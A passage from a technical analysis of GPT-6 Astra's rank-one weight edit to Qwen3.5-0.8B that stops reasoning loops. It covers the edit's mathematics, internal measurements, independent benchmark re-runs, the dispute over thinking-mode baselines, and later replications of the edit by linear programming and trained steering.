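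Qwen's loops begin well before 32,000 tokens, and the edited model finishes two-thirds of its MATH-500 answers within that limit. Goedecke is therefore wrong to say that Qwen starts to loop after 32,000 tokens and so fails on problems that need more, but the mistake doesn't weaken the argument about method. It is also easier to identify the right method once someone has published the solution, and nobody has timed a human researcher on the same task with the same 50 passes. But a specialist would recognise every step Astra took, and the evidence from this session gives no reason to think that a good specialist couldn't have done the same.

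## What the changed weights do

Syed compared the published edited model with the original weight by weight and found that only two weight matrices differ, the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0. Each matrix has 3,584 columns, and Astra changed 64 of them.

### Counting the changes

The edit covers 131,072 weights, but Syed and Barry both count 130,188 that changed. The other 884, or about one in 150, kept their old values because of rounding. The model's files store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, for example, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that rounds back to the old weight.

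The rounding does no harm. TabbyML recorded both models in versions compressed far more coarsely, to roughly four or five bits per weight, and the edited model still reached an answer where the original looped.

The edit's share of the model depends on which weights one counts:

| Compared with | Total weights | Share edited |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, with its image part | 873 million | 0.015% |
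| The rounded size in the model's name | 800 million | 0.016% |
| The language model alone | 752 million | 0.017% |
| The two matrices that Astra edited | 7.3 million | 1.8% |

The download page for the edited model, RikiyaT's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*, lists 0.9 billion parameters, which is 873 million rounded to one digit. The first three percentages are tiny, but they are a poor guide to how strongly the edit affects the model.

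### A reversed signal

The edit replaces each chosen column *w* with

$$w' = w - 6\,(u \cdot w)\,u$$

Here *u* is the loop direction, the unit vector that Astra estimated from its paired texts. The dot product *u·w* is how far the column *w* moves the residual stream along *u* for each unit of activation.

To see what the formula does, split the column into a part along *u* and a remainder at right angles to it:

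$$w = (u \cdot w)\,u + w_{\perp}$$

The edit subtracts six times the first part and leaves the remainder alone:

$$w' = -5\,(u \cdot w)\,u + w_{\perp}$$

A column with a component of +0.2 along *u* therefore ends up with 0.2 − 6 × 0.2 = −1.0. The column used to push the stream towards looping, and it now pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction.

The same calculation works in a stream of only two numbers. If *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and a column is (1, −0.5), the column's component along *u* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2. The edit subtracts 6 × 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96), and the column becomes (0.28, −1.46). Its component along *u* is now −1.0, and its component along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to *u*, is still 1.1. Both numbers in the column changed, although the column's effect changed only along *u*. For the same reason, nearly all 1,024 weights change in each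 real column.

Syed's description of the edit, "flipped and amplified, not removed", is accurate for the columns. Several other descriptions miss the reversal. Kundu writes that Astra "removed an internal loop direction", but subtraction would remove the direction only with a factor of one, and Astra used a factor of six. TabbyML and Maier correctly write that Astra subtracted the direction, but they leave out the factor.

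Kundu likens the edit to ablating a single direction, a standard interpretability method that removes a behaviour by deleting whatever the model writes along that direction. During its session, Astra tried this deletion on every column of the two matrices, then went well beyond it.

### One vector in varying amounts

Every edited column in a layer changes by some multiple of *u*. If *v* is the list of these multiples, then the whole change to that layer's matrix is

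$$\Delta W = u\,v^{\top}, \qquad v_j = -6\,(u \cdot w_j)$$

with *v* equal to zero for the 3,520 columns that Astra left alone. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one. Syed checked the published weights against this form and found that it accounts for the change in each layer to within 0.2–0.3%, and rounding probably explains the rest.

A rank-one change contains much less information than the number of edited weights suggests. Someone with the original model could compute all 65,536 new weights in a layer from the 1,024 numbers of *u*, a list of 64 columns and the number 6.

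The formula also gives the edit's effect on the model as it runs. If *h* is the list of the MLP's activations at a token, the edited layer updates the residual stream as follows:

$$x \leftarrow x + Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u$$

The first two terms are what the original layer computes. The edit adds the third, which is always a multiple of *u*. The multiple depends on how active the 64 edited neurons are at that token. (A neuron here means one activation together with the column that it multiplies.)

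Suppose there are only two edited neurons, with components of 0.2 and −0.1 along *u*. At one token their activations are 1 and −2. Activations can be negative in this model, so the second neuron also pushes towards looping, and together they write 1 × 0.2 + (−2) × (−0.1) = 0.4 along *u*. After the edit they write −2.0. At another token the activations are 0.1 and 0, so the neurons write 0.02 before the edit and −0.1 after it. The edit therefore changes the stream by −2.4 along *u* at the first token and by −0.12 at the second, a 20-fold difference.

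Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. The simplest form adds the same vector in the same amount at every token. Wang and colleagues show that the Astra edit is equivalent to a "context-dependent" version, in which the direction is fixed and the amount is a linear function of the current activations. They therefore object to the description "native weight editing". The equivalence is algebraically correct and holds for any rank-one change to a weight matrix. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image and video generators, likewise describes the smallest kind of LoRA, a trained add-on to a weight matrix, as "a steering vector whose weight depends on the input".

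Astra stored the steering in the model's weights, so any program that runs Qwen3.5-0.8B can run the edited model without extra code to add a vector at each token. Although this is weight editing, the term "steering" is more useful for understanding why the model's behaviour changes, because it describes what the correction does rather than where Astra put it.

The edit's effect may depend on the input partly because of where the edit was made. Many neural networks have bias terms, which are fixed vectors that a layer adds whatever its input is, but Syed notes that Qwen's linear layers have none. A change to an MLP output matrix can therefore affect the residual stream only through the activations, and the size of the effect varies from token to token unless some activation is nearly constant.

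Researchers were already making rank-one changes to MLP output matrices in 2022. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) lists several established methods that resemble Astra's, including ROME, which changes a single fact in a language model, such as the city in which a landmark stands. ROME's edit also has the form *u* times *v*, but the method calculates *v* so that the edit responds strongly to one subject and weakly to everything else. Astra instead set *v* to −6 times the chosen columns' existing components along *u*, so its edit can be selective only if the corresponding neurons already respond more to loops than to useful reasoning.

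### Measurements inside the model

The neurons write 40–56% more along the loop direction *u* when the model loops. Syed measured this on recorded reasoning, comparing recordings that loop with recordings that finish. Across the 64 neurons in layer 15, the average is 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on finished text. Across the 64 in layer 19, it is 0.129 on looping text and 0.091 on finished text.

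The difference between the layer 15 figures is modest. Multiplied by −5, they become about −0.49 on looping text and −0.32 on finished text. So the edit pushes away from *u* in both cases, about two-thirds as hard when the reasoning is going well as when it is going in circles.

TabbyML found a larger contrast by comparing different parts of the same answer. In its recordings, the push that the edit adds is two to four times as big inside a loop as in the rest of the run. The two results are compatible because a looping answer usually starts with some productive reasoning, which lowers Syed's average for the whole recording. TabbyML's comparison keeps the problem the same, but it covers only four loops. A loop also always comes after the useful part of an answer, so some of the difference could reflect position.

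The push also varies widely within a text. The average amount that the neurons write along *u* is only 0.93 times its standard deviation in layer 15, and only 0.76 times in layer 19. If the amounts followed a bell curve, they would be negative at roughly one token in five. At those tokens the original neurons push away from looping, so the edit, which reverses their push, pushes towards it. A constant steering vector would push away from looping at every token. The edit succeeds because it pushes away from looping on average, and Barry and Wang and colleagues later chose better columns and multiples.

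Syed's tests show little sign that the edit damaged useful reasoning. With thinking mode off, when the original model can finish its answers, the edit changed the scores on two mathematics tests and a programming test by less than four points each, one down and two up.

#### How far the stream moves

Syed also measured the cosine of the angle between the residual stream and the loop direction, *u*. A cosine of 1 would mean that the stream points exactly along *u*, and 0 that it has no component along *u*.

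| Alignment with *u* on looping text | Original | With the Astra edit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 0.214 | 0.065 |
| Layer 19 | 0.244 | 0.099 |

A cosine of 0.214 is large in a space of 1,024 dimensions. By Syed's calculation, only one random direction in a hundred has a cosine above 0.08 with *u*. The cosines for the original model's looping text are far above that. The edit brings the cosine for layer 15 below 0.08 and the cosine for layer 19 close to 0.08.

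These figures partly support accounts that describe the edit as removal. The edit reverses what 64 neurons write, but the attention steps, the earlier layers and the other 3,520 columns still write along *u*. The reversed neurons cancel most of that contribution, leaving the stream's alignment with *u* slightly positive. Because the stream loses 70% of its alignment at layer 15 and 59% at layer 19, "removed" is a fair approximation for the stream, though it is wrong for the 64 edited columns.

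They also suggest why Astra needed such a high strength when it edited only 64 columns per layer. At layer 15, the fall in alignment is nearly proportional to the strength of the edit. A strength of 6 lowered alignment by 0.149, so a strength of 1, which deletes the loop component from those columns, would have lowered it by only about 0.025, to 0.19, and left most of the loop signal in place.

The fall in alignment is weaker evidence about the cause of looping than it looks. Astra designed the edit to push against *u*, so a lower cosine at layer 15 follows almost automatically, and only the size of the fall is informative. The evidence that this direction is related to looping is that the edited model finishes far more often, and that a random direction did not help during Astra's session. But loops can also stop without the stream moving along *u*. An edit that Syed made by gradient training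 stops most of them while leaving the two cosines at 0.206 and 0.251, almost unchanged from the original model, so Astra's direction may be only one of many effective places to intervene.

#### From the stream to the next token

TabbyML also ran the edited weights over text in which the original model had looped. Every token was the same, so only the weights differed. The edited neurons in layer 19 were about half as active as in the original model, at roughly 2.1 instead of 4.0 on TabbyML's scale.

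The edit cannot reduce the activity of layer 15's neurons in this test, because a layer's input on a fixed text depends only on the layers before it, and Astra changed nothing before layer 15. Layer 19 receives a stream that layer 15 has already pushed away from *u*, so its neurons fire less. Since the edit's push is proportional to their activity, the push at layer 19 shrinks too.

The edit also lowered the probabilities of the tokens inside the loop. In the original model, 0.4% of them had a probability below 90%, compared with 15.9% in the edited model. Under the MIT settings, a single alternative token that has already appeared passes the top-p filter only when the loop token's probability is below about 85%. The edited model should therefore have more chances to leave the loop.

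TabbyML labels its findings "correlation, not proof". That is right for the claim that these neurons fire more strongly inside loops, but too cautious for the change in token probabilities. That comparison swapped the weights and held the text fixed, so the edit must have caused the difference. Its main limitation is that four loops are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

### Two nearly parallel directions

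Maier and Barry both describe the edit as using a single loop direction for the two layers. Syed also says that both layers use the same direction "up to sign", but reports an absolute cosine of 0.85 between the two layers' directions.

The sign does not matter, because the direction *u* appears twice in the formula for the edit and replacing it with −*u* changes nothing. But the cosine of 0.85 means that the two layers use different vectors. If Astra had used exactly the same vector in both, the cosine would be very close to 1, because rounding changes the directions by well under 1%. The two vectors are about 32 degrees apart. They are still closely related, since two unrelated directions in this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

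The most likely explanation is that Astra estimated the direction separately for each layer. The layers in between add to the residual stream, so the same looping texts would give a similar but not identical average difference four layers later. If so, "one direction" is reasonable shorthand for one estimated effect of looping, and the published weights contain two versions of it. Because the two versions are so similar, a push along the first also moves the stream 85% as far along the second. This fits TabbyML's finding that the edited neurons in layer 19 become less active.

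Both of the layers that Astra edited use full attention, which can look up any earlier token directly. Only every fourth layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B has full attention, and *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) lists these as layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23. The other layers use a form of attention that compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) obtained three mathematics edits from Astra for the same model, and all three were in layer 23, which also has full attention.

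This may be more than a coincidence. To repeat a passage word for word, the model has to find its place in the earlier text, which full attention does well. The MLPs directly after full attention may therefore receive the clearest signal that the text is repeating. Edits of equal size in the neighbouring layers would test this.

### Why so few weights can change so much

A change to 0.016% of the weights can have a large effect on a model's behaviour, because the weights do not each control a small, independent share of it.

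The model uses the edited weights, which are in layers 15 and 19, at every token, and the edited model's answers typically run to more than 20,000 tokens. Each token depends on the text before it, so a small shift early on can lead to a completely different answer.

Astra's changes also work together, because they all lie entirely along *u* and are in the columns that wrote the most along *u* on looping text. If a column were changed by the same total amount in a random direction, typically only about one thirty-second of that change would lie along *u*. Scattering 131,072 arbitrary changes of similar size across the model would be a very different intervention, even though it would change the same percentage of the weights.

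Loops also magnify small changes in the model's behavior. Suppose each round of a loop takes 100 tokens, which leaves room for about 300 rounds before the token limit. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping in each round, about 3% of answers will escape before the limit. If the chance rises to 1 in 100, about 95% will. In both cases the model will almost certainly continue the loop in any given round, so the difference is hard to see in a single round. The score still changes greatly, because the test counts only whether the model eventually reaches an answer. Real answers are more complicated, since a model that escapes one loop can fall into another.

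In three edits that Hu and colleagues report, the number of changed weights poorly predicted the gain in MATH-500 score. All three changed the MLP output matrix of layer 23. One edit changed 1,023 weights in a single column and raised the score by 29.45 points. Another changed 1,037,572 weights, about a thousand times as many, and raised it by only 5.00 points. The third changed 1,981,083 weights, more than half of the matrix, and raised it by 27.30 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the structure of an edit and the choice of target matter more than the number of weights changed.

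When Syed used gradient training to adjust about 131,072 weights at randomly chosen positions, this also stopped most of the loops. That is therefore not an especially small number of weights to change for this fault.

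## Independent re-runs, and the effect of the test settings

Anyone can download the edited model and repeat the MIT test, and several people did so within two weeks. Syed spent only about $19 on rented computing to run eight versions of the small model under the MIT protocol, with two answers per problem instead of four.

The re-runs support the researchers' scores. The argument since then has been about the unedited model's score with thinking mode off, which the post's summary leaves out.

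### The score under the MIT protocol

On 3 November, the day after the post appeared, Carlos Toledo published a check of it. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026), Toledo counted 130,188 changed values in the released files, the same number Syed and Barry found. Toledo also repeated the researchers' test of the unedited model and posted the result in issue #4, a public discussion thread attached to Astra's logs. Novaknown reports that the model scored 7.2% and that 93.1% of its answers hit the token limit. Takehi and colleagues had reported 7.9% and 93.0% for the same test.

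The unedited model's score of 7.9% is low enough to suggest a mistake, such as a prompt in the wrong format, and a mistake in the baseline would make almost any edit look good. Toledo's result makes such a mistake unlikely, as do those of Jonathan Coletti, who measured 7.4%, and Barry, who measured 7.0%. Re-runs that used the researchers' evaluation code would repeat any mistakes in it, but Syed saw the same looping with different sampling settings and a much shorter token limit.

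Coletti's edited model scored 50.2%, a gain of 42.8 points, compared with a gain of 40.2 points in the MIT post. Yang and colleagues measured 51.7% for the edited model, Barry 50.9% and Syed 55.7%. The edited model's card lists 51.0%.

The six scores span 7.6 points. The post's 48.1% is the lowest, which means little by itself. The share of answers that hit the limit barely varies, at 33.1% in the post, 31.6% on the edited model's card and 32.0% in Syed's run, so the edit prevents about as many loops each time.

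Some of the spread in the scores is chance, especially in Syed's smaller run. Some probably comes from the grading programs, which need rules for whether 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer and for what to do when a text contains several boxed results. Two teams testing the same weights can easily get scores that differ by a few points, so small differences mean more when a single team measured both scores.

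Maier reports that the Hugging Face engineer who rebuilt the edited model from the commands in Astra's logs also re-ran its evaluation. Testing the downloaded weights shows only that they score about 50%, while rebuilding them also shows that Astra's session produced them and that nobody improved them afterwards.

The engineer's result may be the 51.0% on the edited model's card. But Maier gives neither a score nor a name, and Syed describes the 51.0% as the MIT researchers' own re-run, so it is safer not to count the engineer's result and the 51.0% as separate confirmations.

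### With thinking mode off

Toledo also ran the unedited model with thinking off, using the sampling settings that Qwen recommends for that mode and the same limit of 32,768 tokens. Novaknown reports a score between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the answers are counted. Six of the 2,000 answers hit the limit, compared with about 1,860 when thinking was on. Toledo told the researchers that with Qwen's recommended settings "the unedited model lands where the edited one lands under yours".

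The range of 7.7 points amounts to about 154 answers. Credit for unfinished answers can explain at most six of them. The rest must be finished answers that count as correct under one rule but not another, perhaps because the model gave the right result without putting it in a box. Depending on the rule, the unedited model scores anywhere from four points below the edited model's 48.1% to almost four points above it.

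The score also depends heavily on the token limit. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, Toledo's score for the unedited model fell to 30.0%. If Toledo used the counting rule that gave 44.0%, about a third of the correct answers were longer than 8,000 tokens. That is very long for a model that is supposed to answer directly. Toledo agreed that the result "depends on the token limit as much as on the model".

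The sampling settings may cause much of that length. Syed also tested the unedited model with thinking off, but had it pick the most likely token every time, with no presence penalty. It scored 41.0% with a length limit no higher than Toledo's shorter one. So with suitable sampling settings, the unedited model can solve about two-fifths of these problems without thinking mode or long answers.

#### Coletti's four scores

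Toledo compared the unedited model with itself in two modes. Coletti also tested the edited model in both, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the mode. Novaknown gives the MATH-500 scores:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off | Effect of turning thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.4% | 45.8% | +38.4 points |
| Astra edit | 50.2% | 43.6% | −6.6 points |
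| Effect of the edit | +42.8 points | −2.2 points | |

Either the edit or turning thinking off raises the original 7.4% by about 40 points. Using both gives 43.6%, slightly worse than using either one alone. If the edit had improved the model's mathematics and turning thinking off had stopped the loops, the two gains should have added up at least partly. They don't, as one would expect if both changes remove the same obstacle.

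These scores also provide the closer control that the MIT experiment lacked, because they include Qwen itself in a mode where it hardly ever runs out of tokens. Astra's edit does not raise Qwen's score in that mode, which is better evidence than the Gemma result that the edit adds no mathematical ability.

The edit may even do slight harm. Coletti measured a loss of 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −4.3 to −0.1, which barely excludes zero. Syed found a larger fall with thinking off, from 41.0% to 37.2%, with a p-value of 0.07. (If the edit made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.) Neither result is strong evidence alone, and both tests used the same 500 problems, but together they make a small loss on MATH-500 likely.

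The evidence for harm on other tests is weaker. Coletti found that, with thinking off, the edited model scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 points lower on IFEval. In Syed's run, the GSM8K score rose from 55.5% to 57.3%.

A small drop in performance would fit how the edit works, because the edited neurons push away from the loop direction even when the reasoning is going well. With thinking off, there are few loops to stop, so the push disturbs the model with little benefit. Astra could hardly have noticed this problem, because nearly all the practice answers from the model it was working on looped.

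### What Qwen recommends

The MIT protocol differs from Qwen's defaults most clearly by turning thinking on. Novaknown lists two other differences. By its account, the model card recommends a temperature of 1.0 for thinking mode, with 0.6 kept for coding and image tasks, and a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition mathematics. Takehi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

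#### Temperature

Kundu, by contrast, says the card lists 0.6 for reasoning benchmarks. Either way, the researchers used one of Qwen's own values, but if Novaknown is right, it was not the one meant for mathematics problems written as text.

A temperature of 1.0 would give the model more chances to leave a loop. If there were only one alternative to the looping token, and it had already appeared, it would pass the top-p filter whenever the looping token's original probability was below 95%, rather than below about 85%. But one different word often isn't enough to end a loop.

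Raising the temperature to 1.0 would also weaken the presence penalty, because the program divides the penalty by the temperature. The penalty would make a repeated token only about 4.5 times less likely relative to a new one, instead of 12 times. So although the higher temperature would otherwise help the model escape repetition, the weaker penalty would make escaping harder.

At a temperature of 1.0, the original model would probably score higher on MATH-500 than the 7.9% in the MIT post, but it would probably still fail to finish most problems. In Kundu's test, at the equivalent of a temperature of 0.88, 79% of the answers still hit the length limit.

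The Qwen team reports that the unedited model scores 44.0% on IFEval with thinking on, while Takehi and colleagues measured 21.0%. Scoring differences could explain part of the gap, because a tester can give credit for each instruction followed or only for prompts where the model followed every instruction. But sampling settings could explain nearly all of it, since Kundu's higher-temperature settings alone brought the unedited model to 52.2%.

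The claim that the edit triples the IFEval score depends on a baseline less than half the Qwen team's own figure of 44.0%. The edited model's 62.3% is a rise of about 18 points from the Qwen team's figure, compared with 41 points from the lower baseline.

#### Token limit

The recommended limit for competition mathematics is 81,920 tokens, two and a half times the MIT protocol's limit of 32,768. A longer limit could help both versions of the model, and a rough calculation suggests that it would help the edited one more. If unfinished answers kept finishing at the average rate of the first 32,768 tokens, the original model would have finished 17% of its answers by 81,920 tokens instead of 7%, and the edited model 94% instead of 67%.

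These estimates are too high, because the answers still running at 32,768 tokens include the most persistent loops and attempts at the hardest problems. Many of the answers that finished later would also be wrong. Still, the edited model has more to gain from a longer limit, so the shorter limit is unlikely to have exaggerated the benefit of the edit and, if anything, probably understated it.

Whether thinking is on or off affects the score much more than either of these settings. Turning it off raised the unedited model's score by 38 points in Coletti's re-run and by at least 36 in Toledo's.

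### The dispute over the baseline

Novaknown accuses the researchers of switching on the mode that Qwen warns against and then measuring their fix against it. The researchers reply in their post's FAQ that they tested "a reasonable setting where the model loops". They accept that turning thinking off raises the original model's score, but add that "it does not fix the weights".

The reply is sound as a defence of the experiment. One can only test a repair where the fault occurs, and with thinking off there is almost nothing to repair. The right test of whether the Astra edit fixes thinking mode is to compare the original and edited models with thinking on, under identical settings. That comparison shows a gain of 40 to 44 points.

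A user who turns thinking off to avoid the loops also gives up the benefit of a working thinking mode. In the Qwen team's own results, thinking raises this model's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 13 points.

The phrase "fix the weights" is more debatable. It suggests that the weights are faulty however they are used, but with thinking off, the model almost never runs out of tokens on the same weights. The fault appears with thinking on, and repairing it seems to make the model slightly worse with thinking off.

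The defence doesn't support the broader claim that Astra made Qwen better at mathematics. Someone who wants correct answers from this model can choose the mode, so they would compare its best score without the edit to its best score with it. In Coletti's re-run, those scores are 45.8% and 50.2%, a difference of 4.4 points. Changing one setting in the original model gives about 90% of the gain from Astra's 20-hour session.

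The 4.4-point advantage is less certain than the 42.8-point one. It is probably not due to chance, since Coletti's margin of error for the comparison with thinking off was about two points, but a comparison between modes is likely to have a wider margin. In Toledo's results, changing the counting rule alone can move the unedited model's score by more than 4.4 points. The advantage also depends on a high token limit. The edited model's answers average about 22,000 tokens in Syed's run, and with a limit of 8,000 it scores well below the unedited model with thinking off.

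A person who downloads the edited model and leaves thinking off, which is Qwen's default, gets the 43.6% score. Novaknown concludes that anyone who believed the headlines and downloaded the edit "got a slightly worse model". That is true for users who kept the default, but the edit was not meant for them. Users who had been running the original with thinking on would see a large improvement.

Radar Digital cautions that Toledo's 44% is not directly comparable with the edited model's score, because the tests used different configurations. This is a good reason not to use it to estimate the effect of the 131,072 changed weights. But finding out how well the unedited model can do with sensible settings requires letting the settings vary.

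Syed calls the score with thinking off "the fair baseline" and also applies it to edits Syed made that stop the loops. Those edits look far less impressive by this comparison, since most only bring thinking mode up to about the level of the default. Syed recommends that anyone claiming a gain from such an edit also report the score with thinking off, at more than one token limit. Takehi and colleagues could easily have added that score to their table, which would have prevented much of the confusion.

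The researchers acknowledge in the body of their post that "fixing loops, however, is not the same as making a model better at math". Novaknown complains that the summary at the top omits this and goes straight to the two scores, which headline writers turned into "6× Better at Math". The summary accurately states that the researchers used "the same sampling settings" for both models, but it doesn't mention that those settings turn on a mode in which the original almost always fails.

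The factor of six is especially misleading because it comes mostly from the low starting score of 7.9%. In Coletti's re-run, the edited model with thinking on solves 6.8 times as many problems as the original with thinking on, but only 1.1 times as many as the original with thinking off.

### The gain over the default on easier tests

MATH-500 may understate what the repair is worth to someone who now runs Qwen with thinking off. The gain over the default looks larger on the other two tests:

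| Test | Original, thinking on | Original, thinking off | Astra edit, thinking on | Gain over thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.4% | 45.8% | 50.2% | 4.4 points |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 55.5% | 67.1% | 11.6 points |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 52.1% | 62.3% | 10.2 points |

The MATH-500 scores all come from the same re-run, by Coletti, but the other two rows each combine scores from different sources. Their scores with thinking on come from the MIT researchers, while Syed measured the 55.5% on GSM8K and the Qwen team published the 52.1% on IFEval. The gains on GSM8K and IFEval are therefore much less certain than the gain on MATH-500.

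The GSM8K gain may be too high. Syed's method of always picking the most likely token gave the unedited model 41.0% on MATH-500 with thinking off, nearly five points below Coletti's 45.8%. If the method lowered the unedited model's GSM8K score by as much, the true gain would be about seven points. The IFEval gain could be too high or too low, because the Qwen team and the MIT researchers may have scored the test differently.

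A larger gain on easier problems would make sense. The edited model still runs out of tokens on a third of its MATH-500 answers, which cancels much of the benefit of thinking for longer. Primary-school word problems need less reasoning, so more of the answers should finish. The repaired thinking mode could then beat the direct answers by a useful margin, as Qwen intended.

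## The same repair built without GPT-6 Astra

To repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, Astra had to choose a direction to push against, two layers to edit, which columns to edit in each layer, and a strength. To test how much any of these choices needed a frontier model, one can make it by a simpler method and measure the score again. Barry did this for the columns and the strength, and then for the direction as well. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, kept a fixed direction and trained the part of the edit that sets how hard to push.

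### Choosing the columns with a linear program

At each token, the edit pushes along the loop direction *u* by *v·h*, and a negative value pushes away from looping. The list *v* has one number for each column, and Astra's rule set all of them from two choices: how many columns to edit and how strongly.

Barry realised that an algorithm could calculate *v* directly, because the requirements for a good *v* are easy to state. It should push firmly away from looping at tokens inside a loop and hardly push at all while the reasoning is going well. Both requirements can be written as inequalities on weighted sums of the entries of *v*. Finding the smallest *v* that satisfies them all is a linear program, and good solvers for linear programs have existed for decades.

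Barry took tokens from the unedited model's own answers and sorted them into two groups. The looping tokens (*R*) came from deep inside a loop, and the productive tokens (*P*) came from well before any loop began. With *h* recorded at every token *t*, the linear program is

$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{ for } t \in R, \qquad |v \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } t \in P$$

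The edit must push away from looping by at least δ at every looping token. Its push must be no larger than ε in either direction at every productive token. Among the lists that meet these conditions, the solver returns the one whose entries have the smallest total size. No list met every condition, so Barry allowed violations and added a penalty for each to the total the solver minimises.

The L1 norm is the total size of the entries, ignoring their signs. Minimising it tends to leave most entries at exactly zero, which is why the method edits few columns. Suppose an MLP has only two neurons, with activations of 2 and 1 at looping tokens, and the edit must push by at least 1. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the changes to the two columns, they must satisfy 2*v*₁ + *v*₂ ≤ −1. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (−0.5, 0), which changes only the first column because each unit of change there produces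 twice as much push as in the second. Minimising the sum of the squares would instead give (−0.4, −0.2), which changes both columns.

The conditions on productive tokens can change which column the solver uses. Suppose ε is 0.1, and the first neuron also has an activation of 1 during productive reasoning, while the second is inactive. The first entry then cannot be larger than 0.1 in size, and the smallest solution becomes (−0.1, −0.8), which relies mostly on the neuron that is active only in loops. Astra's rule ranked the columns only by what they wrote on looping text, so it did not account for their effect on productive text.

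On real text the solver still used more columns than Barry wanted, so Barry kept the eight columns with the largest effect in each layer, fixed the rest at zero and solved the problem again. Eight columns in each of two layers hold 16,384 weights, an eighth as many as Astra edited. A standard solver needed more than 20 minutes for each solution, so Barry wrote one that ran on a graphics processor and came within 0.2% of the best possible total in about a minute. Neither solver calculates gradients through Qwen, so Astra could arguably have used the same method without breaking the MIT rules.

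Barry tuned the program's settings on 128 separate problems, then tested the edits on data that had played no part in fitting or tuning:

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from a repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

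With Astra's direction, the linear program's edit scores slightly higher than Astra's on the two mathematics tests and slightly lower on IFEval. These differences are so small that the two edits are best treated as equal. The linear program therefore matched Astra on the part of the work that took Astra about eight hours and more than half its forward passes.

Comparing eight hours with a minute or two overstates the linear program's speed advantage, because it leaves out the time Barry spent collecting and labelling Qwen's answers, writing a solver and tuning the settings. Barry also knew from Astra's logs that pushing along one direction in two particular layers would work. The scores don't depend on how long either method took, though, and they show that choosing the columns didn't require a language model.

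They also suggest that whether the push is selective hardly matters. By Syed's measurements, the Astra edit pushes about two-thirds as hard during useful reasoning as it does on looping text. If that made the model get many more problems wrong, an edit designed to avoid pushing during useful reasoning should have scored clearly higher, at least to the extent that the solver could satisfy those conditions.

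Barry also reports that a steering vector has the same effect. A push that is the same at every token doesn't require choosing columns. Syed similarly found that three fixed vectors could match the accuracy of a gradient-trained edit to the first three layers. Astra seems to have spent most of its time choosing columns, the part of the edit that affected the score least. It still had to choose some, because the task was to change the weights, and Qwen's linear layers have no bias terms in which to store a fixed push.

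### What the linear program still takes from Astra

The last row of the table shows an edit made without Astra's direction or any other language model's help in finding one. A simple repetition detector labelled the tokens in Qwen's own answers as looping or productive. Barry then calculated a direction from the two groups in the same way as Astra had from its written texts. The resulting edit raises the MATH-500 score by 40.8 points, which is 93% of the Astra edit's 43.9-point gain in the same set of tests.

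But both of Barry's edits use layers 15 and 19, which Astra had chosen. Someone starting from scratch would have to find those layers, or others that work as well. The search would be small, since the model has only 24 layers and a researcher could try an edit in each. Some layers may be better than others. The best of the three layer-23 edits that Hu and colleagues report gained about 29 points, though those edits also differed from Astra's in other ways.

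An algorithm might be able to choose the layers too. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses only forward passes and no gradients. It first collects statistics from the network in one pass and selects which layers and matrices to edit, with a "blind" option for when nobody has specified where to look. It then computes the new weights, and an optional last stage determines whether to keep them. Running this pipeline on Qwen3.5-0.8B without any information about layers 15 and 19 would be a good test of Astra's contribution.

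Barry could use a repetition detector only because everyone already knew that the model was looping. That diagnosis was the easiest part of the problem, but an algorithm of this kind would not have identified repetition as the thing to measure.

### Short written texts and long real answers

Wang and colleagues call *v* a "sensing vector" because it reads the activations at each token and sets the size of the push. They generalised Astra's edit by training the sensing vector while keeping the direction fixed. This made the edit more effective, so Astra's rule for setting the strengths was not the best one. However, the MIT rules had forbidden training, so some of the shortfall reflects those rules more than Astra's judgement.

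A trained *v* improves on Astra's, while the linear program only equals it, plausibly because the linear program can do no better than the target it is given. Barry's target was to push at tokens labelled as looping and leave the others alone. Training can adjust the push in ways that the labels don't capture.

Astra did best in its choice of texts, since Wang and colleagues found its short written texts substantially more effective than Qwen's real answers. Barry's two edits roughly show the size of this advantage, because they use the same solver, layers and number of columns. The edit using Astra's direction scored 3.9 points higher on MATH-500 and 4.2 points higher on GSM8K, but 0.7 points lower on IFEval. The GSM8K result is the better evidence because that test has more than twice as many problems as MATH-500, and a 4.2-point gap on it is unlikely to be chance.

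Four points is less than "substantially" might suggest, perhaps because of how Barry's method works. In Astra's rule, the direction determines both where the edit pushes the stream and how strongly each column contributes, so a poor direction does damage twice. Barry's linear program recalculates the columns for whatever direction it receives, so it may make up for some of the error. Even so, of the choices outsiders have replaced, only the texts had a substitute that did noticeably worse.

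### Is the technique new?

Directional ablation is the known technique closest to Astra's, and it uses the same formula at a lower strength. Wang and colleagues describe the whole repair as "activation steering with clever use of synthetic data".

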